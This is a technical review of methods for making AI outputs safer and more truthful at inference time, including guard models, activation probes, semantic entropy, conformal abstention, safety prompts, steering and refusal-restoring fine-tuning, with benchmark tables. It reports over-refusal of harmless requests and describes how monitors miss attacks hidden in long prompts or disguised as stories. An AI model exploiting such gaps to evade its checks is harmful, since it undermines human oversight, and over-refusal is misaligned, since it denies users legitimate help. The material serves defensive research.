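OpenAI released two open-weight guards of this kind in October 2025, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they take a policy and a piece of content, write out their reasoning about how the policy applies, and give a verdict. A developer can read the reasoning to find which sentence of the policy caused a mistake. The guards follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool trained by reinforcement learning to match human experts'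 judgements.

That training clearly helped. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the two guards scored 46.3 and 43.6 percent on a test with several policies at once, while the ordinary models they came from scored 32.5 and 32.1 percent. The scores look low because an item counts as correct only if the guard applies every policy correctly. With five independent policies, a guard that was right 86 percent of the time on each would get all five right only 47 percent of the time.

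OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a model that reasons about each message, and that this reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computation. In some of its launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16 percent of all computation. OpenAI therefore uses small classifiers to choose which messages need the slower check.

Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, works without written reasoning. *Introducing Shieldstral* (Mistral, 2026) describes it as a 3-billion-parameter model that runs on one 16-gigabyte GPU. The user phrases the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and the software reads the model's logits for "yes" and "no". If these are 2.0 and 0.5, softmax gives "yes" a probability of 82 percent. The user can choose how high this probability must be before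 the service blocks something.

Guards trained to follow supplied policies handle some policies better than others. Feng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter guard judged 89 percent of cases correctly on their own test but 72 percent on DynaBench, a test created by the developers of DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard. DynaGuard scored 80 percent on DynaBench but 64 percent on Feng and colleagues' test, where it flagged about 45 percent of the records that broke no rule. Because each guard did better on its developers' test, operators should try a guard on their own policies before relying on these figures.

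### Error rates and running costs in 2026

The fullest recent comparison comes from the company Reflection. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tests the company's own guard against seven other open models on 3,195 requests and 4,338 responses, with each threshold set so that the model flags at most 5 percent of safe items. The table shows Reflection's guard, the four other dedicated guards and one general-purpose model prompted with the same policy. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it gives both the total and the active parameter counts.

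| Model | Parameters | Compute per item (Iris = 1) | Harmful requests caught (%) | Harmful responses caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 28.7B, 3.2B active | 1.0 | 78.6 | 93.2 |
| Shieldstral | 3B | 2.0 | 40.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8B | 2.8 | 45.2 | 65.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 21B, 3.6B active | 3.0 | 66.1 | 35.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 117B, 5.1B active | 3.2 | 62.3 | 31.0 |
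| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 27B | 14.2 | 66.1 | 39.5 |

The reasoning guards did badly on responses partly because of the 5 percent limit. Their scores are mostly close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold slightly can discard many correct alarms. With a 10 percent limit, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 67.4 percent of harmful responses instead of 35.4 percent. It wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per verdict. A setting with less reasoning halved the computation but caught only 40.6 percent of harmful requests. The two runs used different serving software, which may explain some of the change.

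Iris's lead is smaller than it looks. Reflection trained Iris on the same 14 categories of harm that the benchmark tests, while most of its rivals received them only in a prompt. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris averaged an F1 score of 0.816, compared with 0.819 for Shieldstral and 0.722 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. F1 combines the share of harm caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Iris also can't adopt a new policy without further training.

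Iris, a ready-made guard, was trained on 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 that a larger model had scored. A group that downloads Iris avoids that work but has to accept its definition of harm.

A 5 percent false-alarm rate may still be far too high for a live service. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, Iris would catch about 79 of them and flag 4,995 harmless ones, so more than 98 percent of its alarms would be false. Everyday traffic probably contains fewer borderline requests than the benchmark, which would reduce false alarms, but a rate that suits a team reviewing stored conversations could still make a chatbot unusable.

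General-purpose models can also be better judges than specialised guard models in professional work. *SafePro* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks. When prompted to act as judges, the agents' underlying models identified unsafe instructions much more accurately than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b or Qwen3Guard. A small guard model may follow a policy well but not know enough about a profession to recognise a dangerous instruction.

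### Probes on the model's own activations

A probe takes the least compute to run of any trained check because it scores each token from activations that the answering model has already computed, while a guard has to process the whole text again.

In recent measurements, a probe slowed a language model very little. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with about 350,000 parameters for a model with 501 billion. Running it on one additional GPU reduced the system's tokens per second by 0.6 percent with 64 simultaneous users. With thresholds set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation sessions, the probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while a large language model that read the text caught 72.7 percent. The probe had the advantage of training on over a million labelled passages.

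Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that these probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model. But the usual design failed on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is 2, high enough for the probe to flag the request. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average falls to −0.88, and the request passes.

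Taking the highest score instead fixes this but causes false alarms, since a long harmless prompt has many chances to contain one odd token. One probe of this type flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues compromised by computing a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and taking the highest average. The table gives error rates in percent.

| | Averaging probe | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted |
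|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The ten-token probe did about as well as the language model except on disguised attacks, where it missed twice as many. The researchers therefore combined the two, letting the probe decide alone when its score is very low or very high and the language model decide the cases in between. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to the language model gave a lower overall error than either check alone, though these estimates are very uncertain.

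Anthropic runs a similar combination on Claude. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1 percent more computation. According to *Exstill* (2026), the company's earlier classifiers added 23.7 percent, and the new system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, the 99,900 harmless requests in the earlier example would produce about 50 false alarms instead of 4,995.

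A small group can build a modest probe quickly. In *Undercurrent* (2026), collecting the activations and training a probe for toxic comments took about four minutes on a laptop. When given a randomly chosen toxic comment and a randomly chosen harmless one, the probe scored the toxic one higher 82 to 85 percent of the time. This is much better than chance but not accurate enough to block comments automatically. Each model needs its own probe, and customers of a closed model can't build one. Probes can also be narrow. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that a direction learned for one type of compliance worked in new scenarios but not for a different type.

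### Measuring disagreement in meaning

A false statement is harder to screen than a harmful one, because it may look just like a true one. One clue is that a model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time. In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a measure of this called semantic entropy. The user samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups.

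Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" do. "Born in Sydney" implies "born in Australia" but not the reverse, so those two belong in separate groups. A language model or a smaller model trained to recognise implication can make these comparisons.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia five times and gets "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The groups contain three, one and one answers, so their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With natural logarithms,

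*H* = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

Five answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and five with different meanings would give 1.61. Without the grouping, the three wordings of "Canberra" would count as different answers, and the entropy would be 1.61 even though most of the answers have the same meaning.

This version needs only text, so it works on closed models and the user doesn't have to train anything. It requires five answers instead of one, plus the comparisons. It only indicates whether to trust the model on this question and, unlike best-of-*n*, does not choose among the answers.

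### A threshold with a guarantee

The user still has to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Conformal abstention sets the limit from a small sample of questions with known answers. It works with any measure of confidence, including low semantic entropy, and the measure doesn't have to be accurate.

Take 99 such questions and a permitted error rate α of 10 percent. The user records the model's answer and confidence for each question. Every wrong answer gets its confidence as its score. Every right answer gets a score of 0, because it would not be an error at any threshold. The threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

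*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90

rounded up if necessary. Suppose the model got 30 questions wrong. The 69 right answers fill the first 69 places, so the 90th smallest score is the 21st lowest confidence among the wrong answers. If that is 0.72, the system answers new questions only when its confidence is above 0.72. Nine of the 30 wrong answers would have passed.

This works because a new question from the same source as the 99 has a score that is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. A wrong answer gets through only if its score is among the ten highest, and the probability of that is at most 10 in 100.

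The guarantee is therefore that the system will give a wrong answer to at most 10 percent of all questions, on average over random samples of calibration questions and new ones. The error rate among the answers users see can be higher. If the system answers 40 questions out of 100 and gets 10 of them wrong, a quarter of the answers users see are wrong. The error rate can also exceed 10 percent on some topics, because a rate of 5 percent on four fifths of the questions and 30 percent on the rest still averages 10 percent.

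The true error rate for a given threshold also depends on which cases happen to be in the sample. It typically differs from 10 percent by about 3 points in either direction with 99 cases, and by about 1 point with 999.

The guarantee fails if the kind of question changes. Suppose the 99 questions were about geography, and users begin to ask about drug doses. If the model gets 60 percent of these wrong, and its confidence is above 0.72 for half of those errors, it will give wrong answers to 30 percent of the new questions. The threshold will still be 0.72, and the calculation won't reveal the problem. The same can happen when a provider updates the model. In both cases the user needs a new labelled sample.

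### What gets past a check

Both methods for truthfulness depend on wrong answers looking less certain than right ones. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all five samples, giving a semantic entropy of 0. Conformal abstention can't distinguish such errors from confident right answers. If all five samples agreed on a wrong answer for at least 10 of the 99 calibration questions, the 90th smallest score would be the highest possible confidence. The system would then have to decline every question to keep its guarantee.

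Safety checks have a similar weakness when they make the same mistakes as the model they check. Suppose a model answers 5 percent of harmful requests and a guard misses 10 percent of harmful answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5 percent of harmful requests get through. If the guard instead misses half of the model's harmful answers, perhaps because the same disguise gets past both, 2.5 percent get through.

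Guards can acquire such shared blind spots because many learn from labels produced by other language models. The models that labelled Iris's training data agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88 percent of requests and 83 percent of responses. A guard may also be manipulated by the text it reads. In a test of ordinary chat, a user tried to make the model say a phrase that its system prompt forbade. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 51 percent of the time, and the model it came from resisted 64 percent of the time. OpenAI does not recommend the guards for chat, and the test did not measure classification, but guards also have to read text from people who want to mislead them.

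Even a correct alarm signals only that something is wrong. The service can then show a standard refusal, pass the case to a person or have the model try again. Trying again needs no staff, but *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) notes that language models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without dependable outside feedback. In its experiments, letting a system revise its work based on a judge's reports could also do harm, in some cases because the judge had not seen the task.

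## How do the methods compare when tested side by side?

Most results so far come from each method's own designers, who chose the models, tests and scoring. Si and colleagues ran eight methods on the same four models with the same tests. None improved both safety and truthfulness while also reducing bias. Prompts increased refusals the most, one decoding method improved truthfulness, and steering often damaged the model. But some of the scores are misleading, so not all of the study's conclusions hold.

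### What the study covered

Of the 27 papers the study surveyed, seven present methods that change the prompt, 13 present methods that change activations or weights, and seven present methods that change the output. Most aim to make models safer, but they rarely use the same test, and only two use HarmBench. About half of the methods were tested only on small models, and few papers reported running costs. The field is much larger than this sample. *Inference-Time Control* covers more than 230 papers, though it also includes topics such as pruning and multi-agent systems.

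Si and colleagues tested four prompts (Llama 2's system prompt, SAGE, Goal Prioritization and Intention Analysis), two steering methods, and two decoding methods (DoLa and ROSE). The first steering method was Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), with one vector for refusal and another against sycophancy. The second was spectral editing of activations (SEA), which strengthens the part of the activations associated with good examples and suppresses the part associated with bad ones. They used one version of SEA for truthfulness and another against bias. The study did not include weight editing, so its results don't cover the repairs that Han and Takahashi compared.

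The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each model responded to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and up to 1,000 questions each from TruthfulQA, BBQ and MMLU. TruthfulQA was multiple-choice, and the score below is the share of questions on which the model preferred the true answer. Gemma-3-27B graded MT-Bench replies from 1 to 10. All other scores are percentages. Higher is better in every column except the last.

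**Mistral-7B**

| Method | Harmful requests refused | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 55.6 | 8.18 | 9 |
| Llama 2 system prompt | 90.0 | 50.4 | 76.8 | 52.1 | 7.84 | 23 |
| SAGE | 100 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 26.1 | 9.05 | 100 |
| Goal Prioritization | 99.0 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 32.8 | 8.93 | 38 |
| Intention Analysis | 99.0 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 30.1 | 7.36 | 36 |
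| SEA against bias | 51.0 | 41.9 | 89.3 | 56.5 | 5.07 | 4 |
| DoLa, lower layers | 70.5 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 55.6 | 8.16 | 5 |
| ROSE | 82.5 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 7.16 | 12 |

**Llama-3.1-8B**

| Method | Harmful requests refused | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 30.7 | 83.7 | 45.4 | 7.50 | 5 |
| Llama 2 system prompt | 97.5 | 36.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 7.85 | 10 |
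| SAGE | 100 | 29.4 | 52.1 | 22.0 | 8.40 | 100 |
| Goal Prioritization | 94.0 | 34.6 | 50.0 | 22.0 | 8.50 | 25 |
| Intention Analysis | 98.0 | 40.9 | 60.5 | 26.6 | 7.08 | 23 |
| SEA against bias | 7.0 | 33.0 | 72.6 | 46.5 | 1.01 | 1 |
| DoLa, lower layers | 90.5 | 30.7 | 84.2 | 45.8 | 8.39 | 4 |
| ROSE | 83.0 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 28.5 | 7.81 | 14 |

### What each kind of method did

The prompts made the models refuse more harmful requests and generally resist adversarial attacks better, but they lowered other scores. With Goal Prioritization, Mistral refused 99 percent of harmful requests, up from 67.5 percent, but its BBQ accuracy fell from 86.7 to 47 percent and it refused four times as many harmless requests.

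Si and colleagues conclude that prompts have fewer side effects on newer and larger models. The truthfulness scores support this, since three of the four prompts raised truthfulness on Llama-3.1-8B, but only the plain system prompt did so on Mistral. On bias, however, Llama-3.1-8B did little better than Mistral. The system prompt lowered both models' BBQ scores by about 10 points, compared with 2.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter model.

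ROSE had the largest gain on TruthfulQA for all four models, although Zhong and colleagues designed it for safety. The gain was only 3.3 points on Llama-2-7B, close to the margin of error, but 12 points on the 70-billion-parameter model. Its effect on safety was less reliable. Zhong and colleagues had tested it only on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In the new tests, it raised refusals on Mistral but lowered them on both Llama 3.1 models, from 88 to 70 percent on the larger one. ROSE provokes bad behaviour and subtracts it, and Si and colleagues suspect that it did poorly on Llama 3.1 because unsafe answers are hard to provoke in those models. ROSE also lowered BBQ accuracy on every model.

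DoLa changed little. It raised Mistral's refusal rate by 3 points, or six of 200 prompts, which is within the margin of error of about 6 points either way. DoLa's designers had reported large gains in truthfulness, but they gave the model sample answers in the prompt, and Si and colleagues did not. Much of the original gain also came from free-form answers, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

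Steering produced the biggest failures. The bias version of SEA, using example pairs from BBQ's own training set, raised Mistral's BBQ accuracy by 2.6 points. The same settings lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 11 points, and its replies received almost the lowest possible grade. The truthfulness version of SEA only slightly damaged Llama-2-7B, but it reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench score from 8.95 to 1.00. CAA lowered the MT-Bench scores of all four models, and its sycophancy vector reduced Mistral's from 8.18 to 1.74.

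These steering results used settings taken largely from earlier work. Siu and colleagues tuned the settings for each model and target but still found many side effects, and the best method varied with both. Together, the two studies suggest that careful tuning can prevent a collapse but will not remove every side effect.

### What the methods cost to run

The safety prompts, as shown earlier, hardly changed the time per answer on Llama-2-7B. ROSE more than doubled it because it runs the model twice for each token. Dividing the time by the number of tokens written separates the cost of a method from the effect of longer or shorter answers:

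| Method on Llama-2-7B | Seconds per answer | Tokens written | Milliseconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 324 | 27 |
| CAA for refusal | 10.8 | 403 | 27 |
| SEA for truthfulness | 10.2 | 341 | 30 |
| DoLa, lower layers | 10.4 | 235 | 44 |
| ROSE | 19.3 | 356 | 54 |

Judging by Si and colleagues' figures, CAA took longer only because the steered model wrote more, although they warn that steering slows a model down. DoLa took about 65 percent longer per token, but its total time looks modest because its answers were short.

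Memory can also be a constraint. The truthfulness version of SEA added 2.7 gigabytes on Llama-2-7B and 7.4 gigabytes on the 70-billion-parameter model. That brought the larger model's total to almost 75 gigabytes, close to the limit of an 80-gigabyte card.

### Do combinations work better?

Si and colleagues also tried eight combinations on Llama-2-7B, each with one prompt, one version of SEA and one decoding method. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are percentages.

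| Combination | Harmful requests refused | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MT-Bench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 31.5 | 46.1 | 6.96 | 40 |
| System prompt, SEA for truth, ROSE | 98.5 | 36.2 | 42.0 | 5.91 | 37 |
| System prompt, SEA for truth, DoLa | 100 | 33.7 | 42.9 | 6.20 | 83 |
| Goal Prioritization, SEA for truth, ROSE | 99.5 | 31.3 | 44.7 | 4.71 | 81 |
| Intention Analysis, SEA for truth, ROSE | 100 | 41.4 | 35.8 | 6.34 | 81 |
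| System prompt, SEA against bias, ROSE | 85.0 | 35.9 | 47.1 | 1.89 | 42 |
| System prompt, SEA against bias, DoLa | 83.5 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 1.00 | 30 |
| Goal Prioritization, SEA against bias, ROSE | 69.0 | 27.9 | 47.5 | 1.71 | 61 |
| Intention Analysis, SEA against bias, ROSE | 86.5 | 33.2 | 46.8 | 1.23 | 55 |

None of the eight methods improved safety, truthfulness and bias together. Only three raised accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ, by at most 1.4 points, and all three made the model much worse at conversation.

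However, Llama-2-7B was a poor model for this test because it already refused 98.5 percent of harmful requests. Combining methods could improve its safety on at most three prompts in 200, so the experiment can't show whether combinations would help a less safe model.

Si and colleagues call the combination of the system prompt, SEA for truthfulness and DoLa the best overall. It gained those three prompts and about 2 points on TruthfulQA, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 40 to 83 percent. Judging by the table, though, most users would probably be better off replacing DoLa with ROSE. That combination was more truthful and refused only 37 percent of harmless requests, although it was slower and scored slightly lower on MT-Bench.

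### When a refusal isn't a refusal

Si and colleagues counted fairly specific phrases such as "I can't assist" as refusals, but also ordinary words, including "harmful", "illegal", "I must" and "As an". A model that answered the earlier question about a Python process with "Nothing here is harmful. Use the kill command" would therefore be counted as refusing.

SAGE and Goal Prioritization are the most likely to trigger such mistakes because they tell the model to consider harm before it answers. With SAGE, Mistral apparently refused every harmless request on XSTest, yet its MT-Bench score rose to 9.05, which a model that refused everything couldn't have achieved. Some of the XSTest refusals may be real, since those prompts look more dangerous than MT-Bench questions. But a rate of exactly 100 percent on all three smaller models suggests that the phrase list was matching the safety check itself,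 though only the replies could confirm this. On Llama-2-7B, SAGE also lowered the MT-Bench score, so more of that model's refusals were probably genuine.

The papers that introduced these two prompts measured safety in other ways. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SAGE, used a phrase list without "harmful" or "illegal", along with harmfulness ratings from GPT-4o. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used a trained classifier that was right about 96 percent of the time. Both papers still found large gains in safety, so the phrase list that Si and colleagues used can't account for all of the improvement they measured. Zhang and colleagues also note that a developer can hide the model's written safety check from users. Anyone who scores replies by phrases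 should remove that check first.

A phrase list can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. When SEA was used against bias, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 7 percent of harmful requests. But its MT-Bench replies were nearly worthless and averaged exactly 500 tokens, which suggests that each one ran until it hit a length limit. The model was probably writing nonsense rather than dangerous instructions. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes the same problem in an untuned Llama-3.1-8B. That model's incoherent replies contained no refusal phrases, but a judge model correctly rated them harmless, and the two measures of safety differed by about 34 points.

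Broken text may have distorted another of Si and colleagues' tests. They checked whether each method preserved a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern created by making a model favour certain "green" tokens so that software can later recognise its text. More green tokens counted as a better result. Combining Intention Analysis, SEA against bias and ROSE produced 99.7 percent green tokens but scored only 1.23 on MT-Bench. A plausible explanation is that the model repeated the same few tokens.

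Using a language model as the judge avoids some of these errors. In *sudoLLM* (2025), a phrase list counted "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" as a refusal, so the researchers switched to a model. But model judges also make mistakes. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 replies that a small judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27.2 percent contained a substantive answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses both methods, with a guard model to detect harmful replies and a phrase list to detect over-refusal. With any of these approaches, reading a few dozen replies would reveal the worst errors.

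### What the multiple-choice scores hide

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25 percent. Llama-2-7B scored 23.7 percent before Si and colleagues changed anything, so its MMLU results can't show whether a method damaged its knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.4 percent in their tests, but Ding and colleagues measured 75 percent for the same model. The way Si and colleagues asked the questions seems to have produced scores that greatly understate the models' knowledge.

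It may also have exaggerated the damage from prompts. The model was supposed to answer after the "A:" that ended each question, but SAGE and Goal Prioritization tell it to check for harm first. If the scoring looked for an answer immediately after "A:", it would have marked a model wrong for following those instructions. This would explain why Goal Prioritization reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 63.8 to 22.2 percent while raising its MT-Bench score from 8.95 to 9.30. Ding and colleagues, who let models write up to 1,024 tokens, found that SAGE lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score only from 72 to 71 percent. Goal Prioritization lowered it to 61 percent, so some of its damage is probably real.

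The same doubt applies to bias, because the BBQ questions used the same format. BBQ accuracy also doesn't distinguish stereotyped answers from other wrong answers, so a model that picked options at random would score badly without being prejudiced. Goal Prioritization's drop from 86.7 to 47 percent on Mistral is therefore weak evidence that it made the model more biased. The drop with ROSE is better evidence of a real change in how Mistral answers. ROSE lowered Mistral's score by 19 points on BBQ but only about 3 on MMLU, so the format is unlikely to be the main cause, but the BBQ score still doesn't show how many of the new errors were stereotypes.

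Multiple-choice tests can also miss severe damage. CAA left the MMLU scores of Mistral and both Llama 3.1 models unchanged to the third decimal place with either vector, even where it made their conversation much worse. Most likely, the steering barely affected the single answer that MMLU requires. Using SEA against bias even raised the 70-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 63.8 to 72.2 percent, although its MT-Bench score was only 1.81. Anyone who steers a model should therefore test its free writing as well.

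### Do the results hold on newer models?

The newest models in the study date from 2024. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It tested two of the prompt methods on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One was a version of Intention Analysis that asks for the judgement and the answer in a single reply, and the other was a Self-Reminder with ten principles of responsible research. The test used 270 legitimate requests and 1,080 misconduct requests, which ranged from openly fraudulent to well disguised, such as a request to shorten a methods section by leaving out something readers need to know. GPT-5.5 judged the replies, and a second model's judgements closely matched.

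| Percentage refused | No added prompt | Intention Analysis | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misconduct requests | 58 | 87 | 86 |
| Best-disguised requests | 33 | 76 | 71 |
| Legitimate requests | 2 | 6 | 4 |

These results support the finding that prompts increase refusals, this time without relying on a phrase list. They also fit the idea behind SAGE that models can recognise harm and still help with it. When asked directly, the models identified 91 percent of the best-disguised requests as misconduct.

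False refusals rose much less than in Si and colleagues' tests, where Intention Analysis raised them from 9 to 36 percent on Mistral. Better models, better scoring and easier harmless requests could each explain part of the difference.

The benefit still varied greatly between models. Intention Analysis raised refusals of the best-disguised requests from 8.5 to 86 percent on DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 5.6 to 31.1 percent on Llama 4 Maverick.

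Self-Reminder did much worse in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026). Across 17 models that had violated safety rules in more than 80 percent of cases, it reduced the average violation rate only from 90.1 to 84.6 percent. Over-refusal changed little on most models, but MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, went from refusing 7 percent of harmless instructions to 96.3 percent. The 17 models were the least safe in the study, so this was a harder test than Meguimtsop and Acuna's. A reminder written for the task may also work better than a general one.

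Other results also suggest that stronger models lose less performance when given a safety prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Goal Prioritization lowered Llama-2-7B's win rate in comparisons on ordinary requests from 88 to 74 percent, while GPT-4's stayed at 98 percent. Ding and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-4o-mini's MMLU score by only 2 points, compared with 11 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The two 2026 prompt studies did not measure truthfulness or social bias, and neither tested DoLa or ROSE. ROSE consistently improved truthfulness across the four models that Si and colleagues tested, but a group using a newer model would have to check whether the gain holds, preferably with answers that the model writes freely.

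### Choosing a method

Si and colleagues suggest that users first check what access they have to the model and then decide which behaviour matters most. They recommend prompts to improve safety, steering to improve truthfulness and reduce bias, and decoding methods for modest but consistent gains in safety.

Their scores support the first recommendation but not the other two. ROSE, a decoding method, improved truthfulness more than any form of steering did. SEA raised BBQ accuracy by 2 to 3 points on the two older models but made them much worse at conversation, and it lowered accuracy on the two newer models. ROSE also made both Llama 3.1 models refuse fewer harmful requests, so its effect on safety was inconsistent.

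They then advise users to consider how much computing power each method needs to run, and suggest prompts or CAA when it is limited. CAA needs little, but finding settings that don't harm the model's writing takes extra work. They also recommend combining ROSE with the truthfulness version of SEA, and warn against using the bias version in combinations. The warning is well supported, but the recommendation is based on three combinations tested on Llama-2-7B, two of which refused about 80 percent of harmless requests.

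Llama 2's system prompt, one of the simplest methods, gave one of the best results. On the 70-billion-parameter model, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 88 to 97.5 percent and truthfulness from 41.1 to 43.3 percent. The model's MT-Bench score barely changed, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0 to 3 percent. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on BBQ and 8 points on MMLU, though the question format may have contributed to both losses. A group with a large, recent model could try a short safety prompt like this before anything more complicated.

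## When is a little training the better choice?

If a short prompt isn't enough, a small training run may work better than a more elaborate training-free method. Training on a single example has restored refusals that a model had lost, and fine-tuning made dishonest models more honest than steering did. The computation can cost less than a meal, though writing the data and testing the result usually cost more. Training can also weaken a model's safety. Training-free methods are the better choice when a model is too large or too closed to train, or when a change is urgent.

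### What a small training run costs

The preference-tuning run mentioned earlier took 11 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. If renting a GPU costs $2 an hour, that comes to $22. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about nine times as much computation per token, so the same run would cost roughly $190.

LoRA seems to lose little compared with full fine-tuning at this scale. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reported in 2025 that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as it was applied to all the weight matrices and not just those in attention. LoRA fell behind when the dataset exceeded the capacity of the weights it adds, but changing one behaviour rarely takes that much data.

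The data can easily cost more than the computation. Writing 1,000 sample answers, as many as in the LIMA experiment, would take about 83 hours at five minutes each, or $2,500 at $30 an hour. A group can avoid most of this cost by using a released dataset or having a model write the answers, but it then has to check that the data suit its model.

Training can also make a model less safe, because fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken refusals. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, measured this on a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B by averaging its scores under four kinds of attack, where lower is safer. After ordinary fine-tuning on a new task, the model scored 53.8. Freezing the 10 percent of weights most relevant to safety reduced the score to 34.0, and freezing 50 percent reduced it to 18.4.

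Their own method froze only 10 percent and reached 14.7, because it first changed the coordinates that describe the weights. Suppose refusals depend on the combination 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* of two weights. Freezing *a* does not protect the refusals, because training can still change *b*. But if the software trains the two combinations 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* and 0.8*a* − 0.6*b* instead of *a* and *b*, it can freeze the first and leave the second free for the new task. The method finds such combinations from the model's activations on harmful prompts with refusals, then uses gradients to choose which ones to freeze, so a group needs some safety data even when it is training the model for something else. The method also works with LoRA.

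### Repairing a model with one example

When fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, training on a single example can repair them. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026; not the team behind Goal Prioritization) trained weakened models for ten passes on one exchange. In it, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant declines and advises following security guidelines. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

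| | Original model | After training on 100 harmful examples | After training on one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repaired models kept what they had learned from useful data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on GSM8K mathematics problems mixed with 100 harmful examples. The repair cut its rate of harmful answers from 93.6 percent to zero, and the model solved 84.7 percent of the test problems, the same as before.

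Training on one example also did better than two methods that correct the weights after fine-tuning. After the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model to write database queries, it answered 15.4 percent of harmful requests. Antidote, which removes weights it identifies as harmful, reduced this to 10.8 percent. DirectionAlign, which resets some weights to their original values, reduced it to 2.1 percent but took 1.33 GPU-hours. Training on one example reduced it to zero in about 0.02 GPU-hours, or 72 seconds, which would cost four cents at $2 per GPU-hour.

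The choice of example matters. A Llama 2 model answered 95.2 percent of harmful requests before training on a single refusal. Each of three general refusals cut that rate to 0.3 percent or less, while a refusal about malware cut it to 16.4 percent and one about personal financial advice to 15.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to search 256 candidates for an example that would restore the original model's behaviour on harmful requests and preserve the fine-tuned model's behaviour on its task. Other groups can skip this search by using the published example. Adding more safety examples did little to improve safety and lowered task scores.

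One example can have such a large effect because training on different refusals changes the weights in similar ways. Twenty directions accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the squared size of the gradient from a single refusal, depending on the model. That gradient's main directions also overlapped strongly with those of the average gradient over the whole set of refusals, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap.

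They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of training steps needed does not depend on the number of weights. Each step leaves at most this share of the remaining error:

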